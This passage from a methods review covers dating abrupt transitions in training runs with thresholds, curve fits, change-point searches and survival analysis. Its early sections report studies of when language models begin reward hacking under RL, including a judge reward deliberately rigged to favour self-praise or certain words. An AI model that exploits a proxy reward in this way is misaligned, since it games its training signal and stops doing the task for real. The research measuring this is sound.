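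Running more seeds takes a lot of compute. A run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours on average, so an experiment with ten seeds in each of two arms would need almost 1,000 GPU-hours.

Large shifts are still detectable. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four promising orders for the prompts and trained real models with them. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. Since they chose the orders from simulated onsets and tested them with real runs, the delay is not just the result of picking the luckiest runs. If some of the delayed runs reached the horizon before hacking took over, the true delay is even longer.

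How often a model hacks before RL appears to affect the onset when little else differs, but other parts of the training recipe can outweigh it. Before RL, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed hacking. In all three models, hacking began latest with the 5% set. But Deng and colleagues found that a starting model with a higher hacking rate could take much longer to reach the threshold than one with a lower rate.

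### When the proxy and the true reward diverge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined the onset by the gap between two rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended tasks, with another language model as the judge. To create a known weakness, they added a bonus for one irrelevant feature of the response:

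proxy reward = clean reward + αb,

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The onset is the first step at which both the average gap between the rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature exceed their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result as the onset. The table gives this step, with the earliest and latest results in brackets.

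| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | No onset | 68 (68–79) |
| Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Format | 301 (301–443) | No onset |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |

The ranges in brackets reflect the choice of thresholds, not variation between seeds. Each combination of feature and task appears to have had only one run in the main experiments, so an unusual seed could explain any one of these onsets. If the CV were near 40%, as in the programming runs, variation between seeds could easily produce the difference between 91 and 116 steps. A four- or fivefold difference is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because self-praise came late and particular words came early on both sets of tasks.

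Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. On the instruction-following tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of the favoured words were slightly higher. Ordinary training would therefore reinforce the words along with good answers but discourage self-praise. The same relationship held in representative runs with the bonus changed to 0.3 or 1.0, so it is less likely to be an accident of one seed. They suggest that the model may have needed many more steps in the two runs without an onset, so these runs are best treated as right-censored.

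Onsets from this experiment are not directly comparable with those from SimHack, because the gap thresholds correspond to the feature appearing in roughly 16% to 24% of responses, whereas Deng and colleagues defined onset as hacking in half of them. The difference would matter most for the format bias, which spread so gradually that the twelve pairs of thresholds gave onsets up to 142 steps apart. A gap can also open while the clean reward is still rising, so it marks the spread of the rewarded feature and not necessarily a fall in quality.

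### Why similar final scores are no reassurance

In some RL experiments with language models, the seed makes very little difference to the final score. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems with three versions of the reward and three seeds for each. After 6,000 steps, their 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% of the test problems under one version, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and 61.6% under another, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

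The observed standard deviation was 0.5 points, but with only three seeds, the true value could be from about 0.3 to 3.1 points if scores are normally distributed. Even 3.1 points would be only 5% of the mean score, compared with an estimated 40% of the mean for the onset of reward hacking.

Zheng and colleagues did not measure an onset, and their models had learned from worked examples before RL began, so the two percentages come from different kinds of experiment. Still, final scores can vary little between seeds even when onsets vary a lot. In the earlier example of five runs that jump between 2,000 and 10,000 steps, every run ends with a score of 1, but the CV of the onsets is 53%.

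Models with similar overall scores can also differ in what they learned. Under the strictest reward, an average of 49.0% of attempts on hard problems failed because the program was incorrect, rather than because it was too slow or used too much memory. The standard deviation of this share between seeds was 3.3 percentage points, many times that of the overall score.

### Few studies of sudden skill gains have enough seeds

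Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the onset of useful skills in enough seeds to estimate its spread. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a long plateau followed by an abrupt rise in three combinations of model and task. This suggests that the pattern is common, but results from different tasks don't show how much the onset varies between seeds on the same task. In one of the combinations, performance later collapsed as training continued, so anyone judging by the final score would have recorded a failure, although the model had clearly made the transition.

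*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that RL training moves from plateau to plateau through sudden gains in reward. Its theory describes an idealised learner that starts with a simple policy and switches to a more complex one when the evidence for a higher reward outweighs the added complexity. The switch comes after n* rollouts, where

n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔG.

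Here Δλ is the added complexity and ΔG is the gain in average reward. If the ratio on the right is 100, the switch comes after about 650 rollouts. If the gain is then 10% smaller, it comes after about 730. Small differences in the gain would therefore move the switch only modestly, and a wide spread would need another cause, such as a late discovery. It is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner.

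## What can change-point detection establish?

To compare onsets between arms, a researcher must first reduce each run's learning curve to a single number. The simplest way is to record when the score first crosses a threshold. More elaborate methods fit a smooth function to the curve, find its sharpest bend, or run a formal search for a change point. These methods can date a transition within one run, but they can't show that an intervention moved it.

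### Threshold crossings

If the onset is defined as the first checkpoint to reach a threshold score, one lucky score can produce a false onset. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 100 new two-choice questions at each of 150 checkpoints, and the threshold is 65%. The chance of reaching the threshold is about 0.18% at any one checkpoint, but 23% at least once over the whole run. Requiring two such scores in a row cuts the risk over the run to about 0.05%. The benefit is smaller if every checkpoint uses the same questions, because lucky guesses then tend to carry over from one checkpoint to the next.

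In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026), small networks learned relations between invented entities and had to combine them to answer new queries. The onset was the first of at least ten consecutive tests with 100% accuracy and a geometric error below 0.5. The tests were 25 epochs apart, so a network had to sustain this performance for 225 epochs. The rule therefore cannot detect an onset less than 225 epochs before a run ends.

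Holding rules can also change how many runs appear to fail. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured when the hidden units of small transformers became organised around a common pattern. The measure depends on the order in which the possible answers are listed, and the paper used random orders as a comparison. For multiplication modulo 97, three of 20 networks never reached the threshold in random orders. When the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps, 13 failed. The average crossing moved only from 1,029 to 1,143 steps after grokking, but it covers only the networks that crossed, so it barely reflects the ten additional failures.

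A fixed threshold also favours whichever arm starts higher. Sivasankar's untrained networks already scored better when the order of the answers matched the structure of multiplication. With a fixed threshold, this ordering was the first to show organisation in all 60 networks tested. Sivasankar then required each score to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level, and this ordering was still first in at least 16 of 20 networks at each of three primes. In a related comparison on six other tasks, the equal-rise rule removed the advantage on one. Under a fixed threshold, an intervention that raises the score at step 0 could likewise make the measured onset earlier without speeding up learning.

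Another relative criterion is the time the loss takes to fall to a set fraction of its initial value. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) used this in a theory of how long a transformer stays on a plateau. The criterion doesn't solve every measurement problem. In one experiment, making a particular token appear more often across the training examples shortened the plateau but also made its length harder to measure.

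A score can also fall back after crossing the threshold. Smith, Frank and colleagues developed a rule for animal experiments that accounts for this. According to the method's software page at MIT, learning dates from the first trial on which there is 95% certainty that the subject will perform above chance for the rest of the experiment. A late relapse can therefore move the onset or remove it. The RL model described earlier, which made a transition and then collapsed, has an onset if one counts the first crossing, but probably has none under this rule. A study of timing is clearer if it records the first sustained crossing as the onset and any relapse as a separate event.

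### The sharpest bend and the fitted S-curve

In their experiment on grammatical attention, Chen and colleagues did not use a threshold. They dated each transition by the point where the curve bends most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Here f(t) is the score at step t. The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The starting level cancels out. On a falling loss, the formula finds where the fall levels off, so finding where the fall begins requires reversing the sign.

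The result can depend on Δ. Suppose a score stays at 0 until step 20,000, rises in a straight line to 1 at step 30,000 and then stays there. With Δ = 5,000, the expression is largest at step 20,000, the correct onset. With Δ = 15,000, it is equally large everywhere from step 15,000 to step 20,000, so the estimated onset depends on noise. Δ can also be too small. With Δ = 1,000, the expression reaches only 0.1 at the bend. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the expression has a standard deviation of 0.12, which would easily hide the bend.

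Where Chen and colleagues had no checkpoint at the required distance, they estimated the score by drawing a straight line between neighbouring ones. This makes the formula usable, but it can't date the bend more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows. More importantly, every finite list of numbers has a maximum, so the formula returns an onset even for a run that never learns. Chen and colleagues marked no onsets for the arm in which they suppressed grammatical attention, but they made that decision separately from the formula.

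Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted a whole curve instead:

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t*)) + b.

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1. The constants a and b together set the bottom and top of the rise, and both are ½ for a score that goes from 0 to 1. The jump time t* is the midpoint of the rise, and s is its sharpness. Because the fit uses many checkpoints, one lucky score has little influence, and a poor fit can show that the curve has a different shape.

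Separating t* from s shows how misleading a threshold can be. Suppose an intervention halves the sharpness from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 per step but leaves the midpoint at step 10,000.

| Threshold | Onset without intervention | Onset with intervention | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,094 | 8,188 | 906 steps earlier |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 90% | 10,906 | 11,812 | 906 steps later |
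| 99% | 11,645 | 13,290 | 1,645 steps later |

Timing and sharpness can change together. Miller and colleagues studied a simple linear model and a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. In both, held-out accuracy rose less sharply as the gap between fitting the training data and generalising grew. A 99% threshold would exaggerate the delay in such an experiment, because a more gradual rise takes longer to reach it.

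Curve fitting can't locate t* in a run that is still flat at the horizon. t* could be almost anywhere beyond that point, so any value the software reports is meaningless. A single S-curve with a ceiling of 100% would also be a poor fit for the runs mentioned earlier that quickly reached 95–98% accuracy and perfected the task much later.

### Searching for a single change

A formal change-point search starts from a statistical model of the scores. In the simplest one, which Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, set out in detail, the scores x₁, …, xₙ have one mean up to position τ and another afterwards, plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The search tries every τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error:

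E(τ) = Σ (xᵢ − mean before)² over i ≤ τ + Σ (xᵢ − mean after)² over i > τ.

Suppose six checkpoints have scores of 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 0.9. The total squared error is 1.14 if one mean is fitted to all six. The table gives the error for each possible split.

| Split after checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.948 | 0.533 | 0.013 | 0.533 | 0.948 |

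The best split comes after the third checkpoint. But splitting would reduce the error even if the scores were pure noise, so the reduction has to be large enough to justify a change. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio statistic

LR = [error without a split − E(τ)] / σ².

If σ is 0.1, LR is 113 for the best split. For a split chosen in advance, LR would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. Since the search picks the best of five splits, a safe threshold is 6.63, at which each split has a 1% chance of a false alarm. For a long sequence, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give a threshold of 2 log n, which is 9.2 for 100 checkpoints. This threshold is quite conservative, because neighbouring splits share most of their data. A more accurate threshold comes from simulating many sequences without a change and recording the largest LR in each.

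The same statistic has a second form, which shows what makes a change easy to detect:

LR = [τ(n − τ)/n] × (mean after − mean before)² / σ².

For a jump of 0.8 halfway through 100 checkpoints with σ = 0.1, LR is 1,600, far above the threshold of 9.2. A clear case of abrupt learning will therefore almost always produce a tiny p-value. This rules out noise as the explanation for the jump, but few people would have suspected noise in such a case.

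Changes near either end are harder to detect because the first factor is smaller there. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show by simulation that false alarms are also concentrated there. An apparent onset just before the horizon is therefore suspect, and the best response is to train for longer. If that isn't possible, one can require a minimum number of checkpoints on each side of the change.

How precisely the search can locate a change depends mainly on the size of the jump relative to the noise. Adding observations far from the change increases the power to detect it but hardly improves the estimate of its location. More frequent checkpoints around the transition therefore help locate it much more than extra checkpoints on the plateau.

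The search also tends to overestimate small changes. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 100 observations with a jump of half a standard deviation, which the test detected about half the time. Among the detected jumps, the average estimate was 62% too large. With 400 observations, it was only 7.4% too large. So a modest gain that barely passes the test is probably smaller than it looks.

### Several changes and uncertain locations

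Searching for a single change works less well when a run has several plateaus or the model learns something and then loses it. For example, if a score is 0 for the first third of a run, 1 for the second and 0 for the last, the best single split has an LR only a quarter as large as it would be if the score had stayed at 1.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe a method called PELT (pruned exact linear time) for finding any number of changes. It chooses the number m and the positions that minimise

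total cost of the segments + βm.

The cost of a segment measures how badly a single mean fits it, and β is the penalty for each additional change. When the cost is twice the negative log-likelihood, a common choice is β = p log n, where p is the number of parameters each change adds. A change in mean adds two parameters, its position and the new level, so β is 2 log n, the same value as in the single-change search.

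There are far too many combinations of positions to try them all, but the best solution for a long sequence contains the best solutions for shorter ones. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s observations, and let C(t, s) be the cost of the segment that runs from observation t + 1 to s. If the last change comes after observation t, then

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(t, s) + β], with F(0) = −β.

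The algorithm computes F(1), then F(2), and so on to F(n). To save time, it discards any t for which F(t) + C(t, s) ≥ F(s), because such a t can never again be the best place for the last change. For Pythia's 154 checkpoints, the full calculation involves fewer than 12,000 segments, so speed doesn't matter. Speed could matter for a loss recorded at every step, but PELT is fastest when changes keep appearing as the sequence grows. Killick and colleagues point out that new changes need not appear when one records the same period more often.

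The number of changes detected can depend on the penalty β, which the analyst chooses. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. If a transition appears across most of that range, its detection doesn't depend on a convenient choice of β.

None of this says how uncertain the location is. A Bayesian version gives a probability for each possible location:

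p(τ | scores) ∝ p(τ) × exp(−E(τ) / 2σ²),

where p(τ) is the probability of each location before seeing the data. The formula uses the best-fitting mean on each side of the split. A fuller calculation would average over the possible means. In the example with six checkpoints, suppose that σ is 0.3 and that all five splits are equally likely beforehand. The change then has an 89% probability of coming after the third checkpoint, 5% each for the second and fourth, and about 0.5% each for the first and fifth.

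These probabilities add up to 100% because the calculation assumes exactly one change. If a run may not have learned by the horizon, the model must also give a prior probability to no change. Otherwise it will assign an onset even to a flat curve, as the formula for the sharpest bend does. Some hierarchical models estimate the change points of all runs jointly, so that the comparison between arms accounts for the uncertainty in each change point's location.

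### Smooth rises and correlated checkpoints

A significant change in mean is no evidence that learning was abrupt, because the basic search assumes flat levels on either side of the change. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) states that CUSUM, the standard test for a single change in mean, requires that there be no underlying trend. If a score instead improves in a straight line throughout training, the best split always falls exactly in the middle. The estimated change point is step 5,000 if the run stops at step 10,000, but step 10,000 if the run continues at the same pace to step 20,000. With little noise, both estimates will be highly significant.

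A search for several changes will fit a smooth rise as a series of steps. With less noise, it can fit more and smaller steps, so the first change point moves towards the start of the rise. Fitting an S-curve, or allowing a sloping line in each segment, avoids this artefact. Some methods model drift as well as jumps, but the two are hard to separate. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) tests one such method, DeCAFS, on slow waves with independent noise and no jumps. In about half of these simulations, DeCAFS attributed the drift to correlated noise and reported more false changes.

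Training scores also violate the assumption of independent noise. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, and researchers usually test them on the same questions, so an unusually high score tends to come with others. If the correlation between scores k checkpoints apart is ρᵏ, the variance of a long average is larger than under independence by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The factor is 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, an LR of 100 is equivalent to only about 5, which is below the threshold for 100 checkpoints. Simulations in *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) confirm that tests that assume independence produce far too many false alarms as positive correlation grows.

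A real change makes scores look correlated, because all the low scores come before it and all the high ones after it. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) warns that estimating the correlation ρ as if there were no change can therefore give too large a value and reduce the power of the test. In simulations with independent noise, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that assuming even a moderate correlation made the smallest changes almost impossible to detect. Estimating ρ within the plateau, before the suspected transition, avoids most of the upward bias. For a jump from 0% to 100%, correcting for correlation will rarely alter the conclusion that there was a change, but ignoring correlation can make the change's location look more certain than it is.

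### Checkpoint spacing and the choice of clock

Even a perfect algorithm can't determine when a transition happened between two checkpoints. Suppose someone saves checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 and dates each onset by the first checkpoint that passes. If an intervention delays learning from step 3,000 to step 4,500, the recorded onset moves from 4,000 to 8,000, so a 50% delay looks like a doubling. Taking midpoints changes the onsets to 3,000 and 6,000 but leaves the ratio at two.

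Treating the onset as interval-censored avoids inventing a date. If a run fails at checkpoint a and passes at checkpoint b, its contribution to the likelihood is

P(a < T ≤ b) = S(a) − S(b),

while a run that has not learned by horizon c contributes S(c). The analysis can then use wide and narrow intervals together, although it can't recover information that the checkpoints never contained. Sivasankar had planned to control statistically for when each network fitted its training data. With checkpoints every 100 steps, all the runs on a given task had done so at the same checkpoint, and the control had no effect.

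The unit of time matters whenever the intervention changes how much data a step contains. If an intervention halves the batch size and moves the onset from 10,000 to 15,000 steps, learning happens 50% later in steps but after 25% fewer examples. Epochs have a similar problem if the training sets differ in size. With batches of 500, an epoch takes ten steps for 5,000 examples and five for 2,500, so two runs that both learn at step 10,000 have onsets at epochs 1,000 and 2,000.

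For small transformers, Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau grew roughly as the sequence length to the power of 0.8. Doubling the sequence length therefore means about 1.7 times as many steps before the transition, but about 3.5 times as many tokens if each batch has the same number of sequences. Which figure to use depends on whether the question concerns the number of updates or the amount of data, and the researcher should choose before looking at the results.

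Chen and colleagues checked that their transitions were still abrupt when plotted against the weight norm instead of training steps. This helps show that the abruptness doesn't come from measuring progress in steps. But the weight norm would be a poor measure of progress for testing an intervention that changes the norm, because it would change at a different rate in each arm of the experiment.

Grokking studies often measure the delay in generalisation from the step when a network has fitted, or memorised, its training data. Suppose a network memorises at step 1,000 and generalises at step 10,000, and an intervention brings memorisation forward to step 500 without affecting generalisation. The delay grows from 9,000 to 9,500 steps. Miller and colleagues divide the delay by the memorisation time to compare tasks that take very different amounts of training, and this relative gap would rise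 from 9 to 19. A study of timing should therefore report both onsets as well as the difference.

### Why a change within a run is not a shift

The null hypothesis of a change-point test on one run is that the run's scores never changed level. Rejecting it shows that the level changed, but not that an intervention delayed the change. The null hypothesis for a delay is that onsets have the same distribution in both arms, and testing it requires comparing onsets across runs. Ten runs could each have a change point with a p-value below one in a billion even if the onsets in the two arms were identical.

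Nor does a precise location help much. Suppose that onsets average 10,000 steps and vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1,800, in line with the 18% CV from the 95% accuracy criterion described earlier. Suppose also that a change-point search locates each onset with a standard error of 100 steps. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is

√[2 × (1,800² + 100²) / 5] ≈ 1,140 steps.

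Locating every onset perfectly would reduce it only to about 1,138 steps. If we compared one treated run with one untreated run using only the 100-step errors, a difference of 1,000 steps would look like overwhelming evidence of a treatment effect, even though changing the seed alone often produces differences of that size.

Better measurement matters more when checkpoints are far apart. If they are 5,000 steps apart, using the midpoint between checkpoints adds an error with a standard deviation of roughly 1,400 steps. The standard error of the difference then rises to about 1,460 steps, though most of the uncertainty still comes from differences between seeds.

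### Change points in animal learning

Psychologists have already used individual change points to compare groups. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam introduced a method for finding these points in the learning curves of individual animals. It uses a cumulative record, a running total of an animal's correct responses across trials, so an improvement appears as a steeper slope. The algorithm draws a straight line from the start of the record to the current trial, finds the earlier trial where the record is farthest from the line, and tests whether performance differed before and after that trial. If the evidence for a difference is strong enough, that trial becomes a change point and the search starts again from there.

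The distance from the line after τ of n trials is

[τ(n − τ)/n] × |mean before − mean after|,

so the method compares the same two means as the least-squares search but gives more weight to splits near the middle.

Vega-Villar, Horvitz and Nicola (2019), in *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens*, applied the method to rats that could earn sugar water by entering a receptacle after a cue. They scored how much faster each rat responded to the cue than expected from its behaviour between cues. To guard against relapses, they also required a positive slope in every later segment. In one experiment, 17 rats received a drug in one side of the brain, and 11 of them had a change point within six days. They classified the other six as non-learners, although those rats may only have been slow to learn.

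The reported rise in the score after the change point is highly significant, but it is weaker evidence than its p-value would normally indicate, because the algorithm chose the change point by looking for a difference in that same score. Researchers make the same mistake when they split a training run at its estimated onset and then test whether the two parts differ.

A drug that makes rats visit the receptacle less often also gives them fewer chances to connect the cue with the reward. In another experiment, Vega-Villar and colleagues therefore closed the receptacle to the control rats on some trials, so that both groups experienced the same number of cue-reward pairings. In a later test without the drug, the previously drugged rats still responded less to the cue. An RL intervention that reduces exploration calls for a similar check, because a delay measured in training steps may only reflect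 a shortage of rewarded attempts.

Animal learning doesn't always look like a step. Harris fitted smooth curves to the responses of individual rats and found that responding often began late but then increased fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows steadily from the start, but becomes visible only above a response threshold, fitted equally well. Moore and Kuchibhotla also distinguish an animal's knowledge from its performance. Early in training, their mice told two tones apart better on occasional trials with no reward available than on ordinary rewarded trials. A change point in test performance shows when performance changed under those test conditions, but the underlying learning may have come earlier.

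Rountree-Harrison, Burton and colleagues (2018) compared change points between groups of mice in *Environmental Enrichment Expedites Acquisition and Improves Flexibility on a Temporal Sequencing Task*. They raised 23 mice in cages with running wheels, toys and other stimulation, and 26 in standard cages. In each of 100 trials, a mouse smelled a series of odours and then had to choose the earlier of two of them. For each mouse, the researchers found the first change point at which performance improved.

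They compared the two sets of change points with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their order. There are 23 × 26 = 598 ways to pair an enriched mouse with a standard one. U was 157, so the enriched mouse improved first in about 74% of the pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if housing made no difference (p < 0.005). The groups' success rates did not differ detectably either before or after the change point, so housing seems to have mainly affected timing.

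This is the right kind of comparison, but its p-value was calculated as if the 49 mice were independent. Rountree-Harrison and colleagues had randomly assigned pregnant mothers to the two kinds of housing, and each group came from only two litters. The sample size is the number of units randomised, which was four. With two litters per group, a rank test on litter medians can't give a two-sided p-value below 1/3, even if the groups separate perfectly. Differences between litters could therefore explain the result.

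The criterion for a change point also varied between mice, because Rountree-Harrison and colleagues began with a strict one and relaxed it for each animal until they found an improvement. The final criteria did not differ detectably between the groups, which makes a large bias less likely, but some of the weakest change points may be noise.

When the researchers analysed easy and hard choices separately, some mice had no change point even by the most lenient criterion. For the odours farthest apart in the series, only 12 enriched and 14 standard mice had one, perhaps because each mouse had just 20 such trials. For the middle distance, 20 of 23 enriched mice and 20 of 26 standard mice had one. The researchers compared mean change points only among the mice that had them. At the middle distance, this excluded a larger share of the standard mice. If the excluded mice were slow learners, the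 comparison understated the benefit of enrichment.

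## How are two groups of runs compared when some never learn?

A run that reaches its horizon without learning has no onset, but it may be the run that the intervention affected most. Leaving it out or inventing an onset for it biases the comparison. Survival analysis keeps it as a right-censored observation.

In an invented example, six control runs and six treated runs each train for 20,000 steps. The table gives their onsets in thousands of steps.

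| Arm | Onsets | Unfinished at 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 | 1 |
| Treated | 8, 11, 15 | 3 |

### Summaries that mislead

Among the runs that learned, the average onset is 7.6 in the control arm and 11.3 in the treated arm. These averages leave out the half of the treated runs that never learned. As the earlier comparison of three interventions showed, averaging only the runs that learned can hide a delay or make a harmful intervention look beneficial.

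Some researchers still average only the runs that learn. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how many epochs transformers of various sizes need to memorise random labels. Their averages exclude the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that didn't memorise the labels within 5,000 epochs. Smaller models memorise more slowly, so the averages for the smallest models are probably the most understated. Song and Ye acknowledge that their averages describe only what happens within the training budget.

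Leaving out runs that don't learn before training ends does less harm when the question is about the order of events within a run. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) includes only runs that end with at least 95% accuracy on held-out data. One of its tests compares the onset of grokking with the time of another event in the same run, so a run without an onset couldn't be used anyway. But the paper also examines whether networks grok later when their first weight matrix has a lower rank. For that question, the 95% rule could hide an effect by removing the slowest runs. It would also remove a run that grokked and later relapsed.

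Another common practice is to use the horizon as the onset of every unfinished run. This raises the two averages to 9.7 and 15.7, which are still too low as estimates of the mean onset. The error is worse if the arms have different horizons. If the treated runs had stopped at step 12,000, their average would be 11.2, only 1.5 above the control arm's, even though the networks' learning had not changed. When all runs have the same horizon, the average is a valid measure called the restricted mean onset time (RMST).

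The fastest seed is a poor summary too. Song and Ye report the shortest delay, among ten seeds, between fitting the training data and generalising. They use the minimum because they are looking for the smallest model in which every seed groks, and the minimum is positive only if every seed has a delay. But the minimum depends on the number of seeds. If one seed in ten generalises without delay, a sample of five will show a delay in every seed 59% of the time, and a sample of ten only 35% of the time.

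This happened in Song and Ye's own data. They initially had only five seeds for 269 combinations of model size and task, and later increased all of them to ten. The minimum changed in 53 combinations, and in 12 of these it fell from a positive number to zero. They reran all the seeds for 30 of the 269 combinations on a different type of GPU, which may explain a few of the changes.

Comparing arms by their minimum onset favours the arm with more seeds. If onsets are normally distributed with a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 2,000, the fastest of five runs learns at about 7,700 steps on average and the fastest of ten at about 6,900. Runs that never learn also don't affect the minimum. An arm in which one run learns at step 4,000 and nine never learn has the same minimum as the control arm above.

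### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is an estimate of the survival function that makes use of unfinished runs. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1977), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, explain it for doctors without statistical training. To live for 31 days, a patient has to live for 30 days and then for one more, so the chance of living for 31 days is the product of those two chances. Applied to every onset in turn, this gives

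Ŝ(t) = product over all onsets tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of runs that learn at step tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still training without the capability just before it.

The first control run learns at 4, when six have yet to learn, so the estimate falls from 1 to 5/6. At 6, one of the remaining five learns, and the estimate becomes 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/6. The control arm's estimate is 1/6 after its last onset, and the treated arm's ends at 3/6.

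When all runs have the same horizon, as they do so far, the formula only gives the share of runs that have not learned. It becomes useful when some runs stop early. Suppose a hardware fault at step 8,000 stops the control run that would have learned at step 9,000. Just before step 12,000, two control runs are still training and have not learned. One of them then learns, so the estimate falls from 3/6 to 3/6 × 1/2 = 0.25. Leaving out the interrupted run would give 0.20, and counting it as a run that never learned would give 0.33.

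In effect, the method assumes that the interrupted run would have done as well as the runs that continued. This is the condition on censoring described earlier, and an interruption caused by a hardware fault normally meets it.

Computer scientists have used this method for programs that take too long to finish. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) studied software that solves logical formulas. They ran it on 265,000 variants of 53 problems. It had solved the original problems in at most 95 minutes, but some variants took more than ten days. The researchers therefore gave each run a time limit of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time that averaged 12 hours.

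Because the limits did not depend on how a run was going, they did not bias the estimate. The runs with long limits also gave some information about very late finishes. A laboratory that can't run every seed for a long time could set random limits in the same way.

The flat end of the treated arm's Kaplan–Meier curve, from 15 to 20, doesn't show that the last three runs would never learn. Peto and colleagues warn that such plateaus are very common and are evidence of a cure only if many patients are still under observation at that point.

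They also distrust medians unless the curve falls steeply through the middle. The treated arm's median onset is 15, where the estimated curve reaches one half. If the run with onset at 15 had not learned by the horizon, the arm would have no median.

### The log-rank test

The log-rank test compares two survival functions by going through the onsets in order. If the intervention has no effect, every run that has not yet learned is equally likely to learn next. Just before the first onset, six control runs and six treated runs have not yet learned, so the expected number of control onsets is 6/12. Before the second, five of the remaining eleven runs are controls, so the expected number is 5/11.

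| Onset | Arm | Control runs waiting | Treated runs waiting | Expected control onsets | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Control | 6 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 6 | Control | 5 | 6 | 0.455 | 0.248 |
| 7 | Control | 4 | 6 | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| 8 | Treated | 3 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 9 | Control | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.234 |
| 11 | Treated | 2 | 5 | 0.286 | 0.204 |
| 12 | Control | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
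| 15 | Treated | 1 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.160 |

The variance in each row is the control arm's share of the waiting runs multiplied by the treated arm's share. The expected control onsets add up to E = 2.88 and the variances to V = 1.78. The observed number of control onsets, O, is 5. The test statistic is

χ² = (O − E)² / V = (5 − 2.88)² / 1.78 ≈ 2.5,

which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The unfinished runs have affected the result throughout, because they are among the waiting runs in every row.

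A p-value of 0.11 is not evidence that the intervention has no effect. The example has only eight onsets, and the test's power depends more on the number of onsets than on the number of runs. A short horizon that ends most runs before onset therefore weakens the test, even with many seeds.

E can exceed the number of runs in a group, so it is not a forecast of how many will learn. In a leukaemia trial that Peto and colleagues use as an example, 40 of the 48 patients who received one drug died, but E for that group was 51.95. Of the 54 patients who received radiotherapy instead, 50 died, and E was 38.05. The test statistic was 6.5, with a p-value of about 0.01.

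Peto and colleagues also describe a version for patients from different hospitals. It calculates O and E within each hospital, then adds up each one across hospitals. With training runs, data splits could take the place of hospitals, so an arm would not look slow merely because more of its runs had a difficult split.

### Shuffling the labels

The p-value above uses a chi-squared approximation, which works well when both arms have many onsets. A permutation test avoids this approximation. If the intervention has no effect, the labels "control" and "treated" are arbitrary. There are 924 ways to label six of the twelve runs as controls, and in 104 of them O − E is at least as far from zero as the observed 2.12. The exact p-value is therefore 104/924, or 0.113, almost the same as the approximate one.

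The log-rank approximation and the permutation test don't always agree so well. Rappoport and Shamir (2019), in *Inaccuracy of the log‐rank approximation in cancer data analysis*, calculated both p-values for 90 ways of grouping cancer patients. Thirty-seven were significant under the approximation, but three of those were not under the permutation test. In a published mouse experiment, the p-value rose from 0.042 with the approximation to 0.059 with the permutation test.

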